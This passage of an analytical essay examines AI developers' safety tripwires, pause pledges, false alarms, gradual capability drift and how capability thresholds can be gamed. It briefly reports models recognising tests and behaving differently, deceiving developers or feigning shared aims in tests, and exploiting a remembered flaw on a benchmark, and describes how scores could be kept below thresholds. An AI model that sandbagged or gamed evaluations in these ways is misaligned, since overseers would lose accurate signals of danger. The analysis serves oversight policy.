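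The department lifted the restrictions on its own judgement, just as it had imposed them. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos after the commerce secretary had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company agreed to give federal authorities its future models to test before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. That scale could eventually provide the standard that was missing in June.

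These episodes show that companies and governments will sometimes stop without a tripwire, and can do so within hours when something unexpected happens. But OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a week, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. The pause Karnofsky feared could have lasted years. Nobody has yet shown that either judgement alone or a voluntary pledge would produce a stop that long.

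### What makes a commitment hold

In the invented example at the start of this section, a developer loses 3 units by keeping its pledge once the tripwire has fired. The developer will keep the pledge if something adds more than 3 units to the loss from breaking it, or takes more than 3 units off the loss from pausing. The table shows how several arrangements would change the result.

| Arrangement | Gain from keeping the pledge |
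|---|---|
| None | −3 units |
| Loss of reputation worth 2 units | −1 unit |
| Penalty of 5 units, with a 50% chance of detection | −0.5 units |
| Penalty of 5 units, with a 90% chance of detection | +1.5 units |
| Rivals pause too, so that pausing costs 5 units instead of 10 | +2 units |

Concern for reputation seems to have been too weak to preserve Anthropic's pledge. Some supporters lost trust in the company, but Bove reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in a May funding round, three months after the rewrite. This suggests that disappointed safety advocates cannot do the company much harm on their own, though it does not prove that the reversal did no harm, because investors had many other reasons to value the company highly.

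Outside verification makes a company more likely to face any penalty for breaking a promise. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. They suggest promises that would be easier to check, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Verification helps little if the promise is vague, because an inspector can confirm that a company has a particular control but not that the company is "confident".

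A developer loses less by keeping a promise if its competitors do the same. Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that competitors had not done so. Matching also depends on verification, because each developer needs to see what the others are doing, and it has to include every developer close to the frontier, in China as well as the United States. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump also ruled out "putting on brakes" because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

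Law can provide both the penalty and the matching, since it applies to every developer within its reach. But a law that enforces companies' own policies is only as firm as those policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither the fine nor the paperwork would do much to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments face time inconsistency too, as the Commerce Department showed by sending its letter so soon after the president had ruled out licensing.

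Companies find it harder to undo the parts of a commitment they have already carried out. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and moved its strongest security requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, but it kept the filters and access controls it had already built. It had already paid to develop those, but had yet to bear the costs of a pause or stronger security. A developer that has to build safeguards early therefore has less to gain from abandoning the policy later.

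Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, but a delay of a few months before any weakening took effect would stop a developer from removing a tripwire just as a model reached it.

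## False triggers and what they cost

A tripwire fires falsely when the danger it is meant to detect is absent. If dangerous models are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good test. Suppose a developer releases 20 models, one of them dangerous, and its test is right 90 per cent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. On average, the test flags 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 of the 19 harmless ones, so only about a third of the 2.8 alarms are real.

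The developer could act only when two tests both fire. If their errors are independent, 81 per cent of the alarms will be real, but the pair will miss 19 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 10 per cent for a single test. Acting when either test fires misses only 1 per cent but causes many more false alarms. The table compares the three rules, assuming that safeguards cost 1 unit each time and that a missed dangerous model does either 5 or 50 units of harm.

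| Rule | Alarms in 20 releases | Share that are real | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.8 | 32% | 10% | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Both of two tests | 1.0 | 81% | 19% | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Either of two tests | 4.6 | 22% | 1% | 4.7 | 5.1 |

Requiring both tests is the rule with the lowest total loss when a miss counts as 5 units, and the highest when it counts as 50. A high share of false alarms therefore does not show that a tripwire is badly set.

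AI tests are rarely independent, because the same things distort all of them. A model may have seen similar questions in training, testers tend to use the same prompts and tools throughout, and a model that recognises one test as a test will probably recognise the next. Written biology tests also all fail to show whether a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory. If half of the harmless models and 95 per cent of the dangerous models that trip the first test also trip the second, requiring both tests raises the share of alarms that are real to only 47 per cent.

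OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for four biology tests on troubleshooting laboratory work. Astra beat the expert-based mark on two of them, by 56 per cent to 31 and by 48 to 36, and fell short on a third, by 41 to 54. On the fourth it scored 63 per cent against a mark of 80, or 90 per cent if every refusal counts as a correct answer. A tripwire that required a pass on any one test would have fired, but one that required passes on all four would not. OpenAI kept its stricter biological safeguards.

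### Three kinds of false trigger

Sometimes a test overstates a model's ability. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built a newer test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which can correct this type of error. A test can also become too easy. Anthropic set a threshold on a virology test at 22.1 per cent, the average expert score. By May 2025, even models that Anthropic judged to be below its danger threshold had exceeded that score.

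In other cases the test is right and the model reaches the milestone, but the feared harm does not follow. The virology forecasts described earlier may be an example. AI matched a team of expert virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected, yet in a later laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. A better test of virology knowledge would not have helped, because the weak part of the threat model was its assumption that knowledge would lead to practical skill. This kind of false trigger is hard to recognise once safeguards are running, since a year without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that they weren't needed.

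Finally, a developer may switch on safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. It may later learn that the danger was absent, or it may never find out.

### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that reach its threshold for weapons advice to novices. The company activated them for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply the safeguards to its next top model even if the need was unproven. It wanted them ready before they were required and expected to need practice in refining them.

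The test results were mixed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that people with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. The company's threat analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and the threshold for significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable limit, and every participant's plan had critical failures.

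But the trial was too small to be reassuring. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, and taking them at opposite ends of those margins gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also could not have reached the upper line, because with the control group at 25 per cent, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

Other results were more worrying. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability. It scored 0.72 on the other, within the range that required further evaluation. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte noted substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

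Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so the tripwire was partly precautionary. Anthropic could still use the tests to distinguish between models. Claude Sonnet 4, which it assessed at the same time, reached a ratio of only 1.70 and kept the ordinary safeguards.

The stricter safeguards included AI filters on requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic expected the filters to add "moderate" computing costs and to block some legitimate requests. It limited the harm to users by aiming the filters at a narrow range of information, initially only about biological weapons, and by exempting some vetted organisations. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the burden on its operations reasonable, but that judgment does not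 count the time lost by researchers whose questions the filters blocked.

Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The laboratory trial with novices counts against a large danger in 2025, but in February 2026 Anthropic still considered the evidence on its models ambiguous. The company had reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it kept improving them instead.

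The activation may therefore have been a false trigger, but it was probably still a good decision. If the safeguards would avert harm worth 50 times their cost, a 2 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify them. The activation also let Anthropic find faults in its filters before it had a model that clearly needed filtering.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, treats the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's level for models that can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. It then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating. OpenAI concedes that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make weapons.

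OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models had improved their score on a hacking exercise from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. The company announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level, and it released the first model it treated this way in February 2026. When it launched GPT-5.6 later that year, it treated all three versions, including the low-cost ones, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

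In cybersecurity, stronger evidence of danger soon followed. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, supervising it but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI still concluded in September that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. The early precaution had given the company about half a year of practice before it had a far more dangerous model to protect, though Astra's results do not prove that the February model deserved its rating.

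Biology is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November determination that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biology, which is firmer than saying they are treated as High. A leap in ability doesn't explain the change, since SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. OpenAI seems to have become more confident in the rating gradually, without one decisive test.

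A biological precaution can stay unresolved for more than a year because testers cannot let novices build a real weapon. OpenAI could settle Astra's rating within weeks because testers can let a model attack real software in a closed laboratory.

The effects on users differ too. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A false trigger in this field can leave software less secure by taking a tool away from people who repair flaws. For biology, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99 per cent of safe prompts and refused 66 per cent of high-risk ones. On that evidence, the safeguards rarely blocked ordinary users but let through about a third of the requests they should have stopped. Neither figure covers the test's dual-use prompts, where a working biologist is most likely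 to be refused.

### Repeated warnings and trust

False alarms might also do lasting damage if people stop responding to warnings. American tornado warnings are a good test of this because about three quarters of them have been false. An adviser who acts at a probability of 20 per cent might have a similar false alarm rate, of 80 per cent.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local share of false alarms did not predict whether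 people took protective action. Residents also overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

The casualty figures deserve more weight than what people remember or report doing, because they record what happened. They suggest that people respond less to warnings after false alarms, but still respond.

How forecasters word a warning also matters. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. A developer that announces a precaution would therefore do well to publish its estimate of the danger too.

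Tornado warnings are an imperfect comparison for AI warnings. People learn within hours whether a tornado came, but they may never learn whether Opus 4 was dangerous, so they cannot easily count false alarms. On the other hand, the audience for an AI warning includes companies and officials who would find it expensive to respond and have a reason to cite any earlier warning that was not followed by harm.

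### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

An adviser who updates a probability can end a false alarm as soon as the evidence improves, whereas a tripwire needs a reset rule. But when the estimate is close to the threshold for action, the adviser can end up starting and stopping safeguards for no good reason. Suppose the adviser starts safeguards when the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 20 per cent, and the estimate is now 18 per cent. A test result arrives each month. The first is 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, the second is 1.5 times as likely if it is harmless as if it is dangerous, and later results keep alternating. The estimate rises to 25 per cent after the first result and returns to 18 per cent after the second. Over a year, the adviser starts the safeguards six times and stops them six times, although the results cancel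 out.

The remedy is to start at one threshold and stop at a lower one. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit a month to run and avert 5 units of harm a month if the danger is real, so that they break even at 20 per cent. Starting them costs another 6 units. If each decision lasts a year, the adviser should follow two rules:

start when p > (running cost + starting cost) ÷ harm averted = (12 + 6) ÷ 60 = 30%

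stop when p < (running cost − restarting cost) ÷ harm averted = (12 − 6) ÷ 60 = 10%

The second rule includes the restarting cost because an adviser who stops for a year saves 12 units but has to spend 6 to start again. The adviser leaves things as they are while the estimate stays between 10 and 30 per cent, so moves between 18 and 25 per cent have no effect. Avinash Dixit derived a similar rule in 1989 for firms that must pay to enter or leave a market, and found that greater uncertainty about prices widens the gap between the two thresholds.

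If the gap between the thresholds is wide, the safeguards can stay off when they would be worth their running cost. This happens if the estimate rises to 25 per cent and stays there. A developer that has already built its safeguards can narrow the gap. With a starting cost of 1 unit instead of 6, the thresholds are about 22 and 18 per cent. Higher stakes lower both thresholds. If the safeguards would avert 50 units a month and the starting cost is still 6, the adviser should start them at 3 per cent and stop them at 1 per cent.

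A tripwire can set separate conditions for starting and stopping a precaution, as Anthropic's ASL-3 decision roughly did. The company started the safeguards when it could not rule out the danger, and would consider removing them only if it concluded that the model was below the capability threshold. But a stopping condition is useful only if the evidence that could meet it arrives in time. Laboratory results often come too late, so a precaution that a developer takes for one model tends to carry over to the next by default.

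## Gradual change that no tripwire catches

A tripwire can also fail by never firing while the danger builds up. This is most likely when each new model is only slightly better than the last and the tests are noisy, so reviewers find nothing decisive in any one set of results. If every model is 10 per cent more capable than its predecessor, the twelfth new model is more than three times as capable as the original, but no reviewer has had to consider a change of more than 10 per cent.

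A fixed threshold on a good scale would catch gradual change, because the threshold stays put while scores rise towards it. It fails if reviewers compare each model only with the previous one, if models reach the test's top score before they reach the threshold, or if the developer will act only on clear proof and the evidence never becomes clear.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic describes itself as being in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons, where passing the quick tests does not settle whether a model is dangerous. Likelihood ratios explain why. In the earlier example, a dangerous model was twice as likely as a harmless one to pass the knowledge test. Once 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones pass, the ratio is about 1.04, and a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent. A failure would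 still be informative, but hardly any model fails.

A laboratory trial could move the estimate much further, but models improve while it runs. If capability doubles every four months and a trial takes eight months from choosing the model to publishing the result, the newest models by publication are four times as capable as the one tested. A negative result would be weak evidence about those models, but a positive result would still count because they are presumably at least as helpful.

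By February 2026 the same problem affected Anthropic's tests for the next level up, which check whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its tests. The automated tests were largely saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to rule anything out. In a trial of creative biology, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but the experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the higher level, but warned that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing".

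### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic faced a similar problem with the automation of AI research. Its threshold at the time was a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who worked for the company entirely remotely. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

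Opus 4.6 exceeded some of the thresholds in Anthropic's automated tests and fell below others. With an experimental set-up, it sped up code for AI chips 427-fold, above the threshold of 300-fold, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It scored about 21 out of 45 on a set of hard programming problems, just short of the 50 per cent threshold. Most of these tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

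The survey asked whether the model, with up to three months of improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It also acknowledged being in a "gray zone" and expected models to meet the threshold in the near future.

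Mowshowitz thought the decision to release was right but the process was breaking down. The survey had asked whether a replacement was more likely than not, while the policy required Anthropic to rule one out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have produced the result Anthropic reported, yet an adviser who acts at 20 per cent should have acted on a 40 per cent chance. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

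METR found other faults in the survey. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. In its original review, METR (2026) also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

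METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released the model. Like the laboratory trial, METR's careful review came out after its subject was no longer the most capable model. By May, when METR published the review, Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

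The threshold could also miss a dramatic speed-up in progress, as METR pointed out. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research, so no model would have fully automated the work. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold to include the pace of progress.

### When the measurements run out

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. A tripwire set at 40 hours on that scale could not have fired, however capable the model was. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues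 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers face a different problem. As AI becomes a normal part of the job, it gets harder to find out how fast people would work without it. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). For some of the same developers in a later study, METR estimated that AI cut the time by 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. But the later study may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. METR now considers the method unreliable, partly because developers held back work that they expected AI to speed up.

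Anthropic looked for changes in the slope of an index that combines many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on this method, records that the company accepted that Mythos Preview showed a real increase in the rate of progress but attributed the increase to human research. The notes point out that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not its contribution to later models. A model that greatly speeds up research will therefore affect the index only once the company has built another model with its help.

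### From "not yet" to about twice as fast

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as its new threshold requires. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in that judgement than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

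In its own assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

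An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether progress has passed a threshold of 2. If the interval stayed proportionally as wide, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2. A developer that waited for this would act only after progress was well past the threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted material including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind it. The published data do include models that Anthropic has kept internal, and adding the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone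 who saw only the public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

The pace of progress is also a late signal. Cotra explains that overall progress depends on computing power for training and on better algorithms, which in turn take researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up fourfold to double the rate at which algorithms improve. Allowing for the other inputs, and for good ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that researchers may have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace. On similar assumptions, AI that doubled researchers' speed would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Most of the automation could therefore happen before the overall pace crossed a tripwire's threshold.

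In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. About a week later it told them that it had met the threshold, though no single test result separated the two statements.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection, is a statistical method for detecting small, persistent changes. In AI policy, each reading could be how far a new model exceeds the trend set by earlier ones, measured in standard deviations.

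A simpler rule raises the alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations above the trend. If nothing has changed and the scatter follows a bell curve, this causes a false alarm about once in 741 readings. If the average then rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, each reading still has only a 1 in 161 chance of crossing the line, so the alarm takes about 161 readings on average.

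The cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. Subtract an allowance of 0.25 from each new reading and add the result to the total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes 8.

The table shows six invented readings with an average of about half a standard deviation.

| Reading | Standard deviations above trend | After the allowance | Running total |
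|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| 6 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 1.80 |

None of these readings is unusual on its own, but the total has begun to climb. With a lasting rise of half a standard deviation, the total takes about 29 readings on average to pass 8. The rate of false alarms is the same as under the simpler rule.

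The cumulative-sum rule is closely related to probability updating. A reading equal to the allowance of 0.25 is equally likely whether the average has risen by half a standard deviation or not at all. Higher readings favour a rise, and lower ones count against it. The running total is proportional to the logarithm of Wald's product of likelihood ratios, restarted whenever the product falls below 1. A total of 8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 55.

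Even 29 readings may be too many to wait for. With one reading a month, the alarm would come after nearly two and a half years. With a new model every three weeks, it would still take about 20 months, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold in that time.

A regulator can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms. One false alarm in 741 monthly readings is one every 62 years, which is far stricter than most AI policy needs. If the regulator accepted one every 60 readings, or five years, the cumulative-sum rule would take about 12 readings to detect the change, and a single-reading rule with the same false-alarm rate would take about 19. The cumulative-sum rule would still be faster, but it would lose most of its advantage.

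More frequent readings would also help. METR suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research as earlier indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes also tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Collecting 29 weekly readings would take less than seven months. But readings a week apart come mostly from the same models and staff, so 29 of them contain less information than 29 independent readings. And once a test is saturated, its scores stop rising, so no method of adding them up can help.

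### Tripwires that people might have set in 2020

Some advocates of a pause argue that the public has already adjusted to changes that would once have alarmed it. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", in which developers act as though they had written their tripwires several years ago. In 2020, for example, a cautious person might have promised to stop if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, at least in tests. The advocates conclude that developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the precautions needed and the developers have put them in place. They think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, whether or not it clearly crossed each line.

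The usual reply is that the early milestones were badly chosen. People in 2020 who imagined an AI that deceived its developers probably imagined one that was also far more capable in other ways. Anthropic's discarded self-copying trigger is an example of a badly chosen milestone. Advocates of the retroactive version can also choose milestones that they already know models have passed.

That is a good reason not to treat every imagined tripwire as binding, but it does not justify ignoring them all. Suppose that models pass five such milestones, each 1.5 times as likely if AI is on a dangerous path as if it is not. Any one of them would raise a 5 per cent estimate to only about 7 per cent. If they are independent, all five would raise it to 29 per cent, above the adviser's line of 20. Someone who dismisses each milestone separately misses this cumulative change, as does a rule applied to each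 reading alone.

The argument is stronger when the old commitment actually existed. Peter Barnett of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, objected to Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4.6 on these grounds. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Barnett called it "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Critics did not invent that tripwire afterwards, though they and the company can still disagree about what it required.

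### Whether updaters drift too

Gradual change should not mislead someone who updates consistently, because each small piece of evidence stays in the estimate. But people may judge each new estimate against the previous one. If the probability of danger rises by one percentage point a month, it goes from 5 to 20 per cent in 15 months, even though no single monthly change seems large enough to justify a meeting.

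Expert forecasters can miss a steady change too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Yet Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

An updater can also miss a change by recalculating what counts as normal. Suppose someone using the cumulative-sum rule measures each reading against the average of the previous five. After a lasting rise of half a standard deviation, the first reading is 0.5 above this baseline on average, the next 0.4, and the sixth is level with it. Once the allowance is subtracted from each difference, the rise adds less than 0.5 to the total before the baseline catches up, and the alarm requires a total of 8.

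A fixed baseline prevents this, but someone has to choose the period. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research, and METR used March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering). Almost all of METR's baseline therefore falls in a period when progress was already nearly twice as fast as before. Multiplying the two accelerations would make Anthropic's current progress almost four times as fast as the industry's in the two years before April 2024. This is only a rough estimate, because one acceleration is for the whole industry and the other is for a single company.

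## How milestone definitions are gamed and rewritten

Whoever chooses the baseline, the test or the wording of a milestone can influence whether a model reaches it. A developer can keep a model's score below the threshold without making the model less capable, or it can change the threshold. Keeping the score down is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

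### Four ways a measure can fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out the four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. Most examples involve people pushing a score up. A tripwire creates the opposite incentive, because a developer can avoid burdensome duties if its capable model scores low.

In the regressional form, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so anyone who selects on the measure also selects on its errors. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of weapons knowledge. Part of that low score is luck. If true ability and test error vary equally, a version that scores 2 points below average is typically only 1 point below in ability. Bayes' rule can correct for this when the errors follow a bell curve of known width. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*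 (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result on the real goal.

In the extremal form, pressure on the measure pushes a system outside the range where the measure worked. Computing power was a fair guide to capability while developers spent most of it on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer might stay under a computing limit by training a small model and then applying new methods much more intensively than anyone had before. The earlier relationship between computing power and capability would then be of little use in judging that model.

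In the causal form, the measure and the goal share a cause, so changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but rewarding a system for length makes its answers longer without making them better. A high score on a virology exam may similarly reflect broad training in biology. A developer that removes the exam's topics from the training data will lower the score, but the model may still be able to coach a novice through most of the work.

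In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. For example, a company could make a model score badly on the one data set that a regulator uses. Models can also distort results themselves, because they can recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

### Computing power in the law

A computing power threshold is easy to write into law because a developer can count the operations in a training run before anyone has tested the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same number, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the debate between Anthropic and OpenAI over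 limits.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, although a reply to that post points out that the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run passing that threshold, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research.

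Anthropic did not have to cheat to get this result, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25, but with a sixfold annual decline, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

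Caputo warned in January 2025 that these laws relied too much on pretraining. He cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining might be stalling, and companies were turning to methods that let a model reason for longer before answering. Pretraining progress has since sped up again, at least at OpenAI, but his doubts about computing thresholds seem well founded. Such a threshold can still be a simple way to decide which developers must test their models, but it is a poor substitute for the tests.

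### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base shared limits partly on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −log(probability given to the actual next token)

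Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.73 means about 48 per cent.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. A model's prediction loss can therefore summarise its broad ability, including abilities nobody is testing for. Loss also saturates less easily than a benchmark, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, though he does not know which ones.

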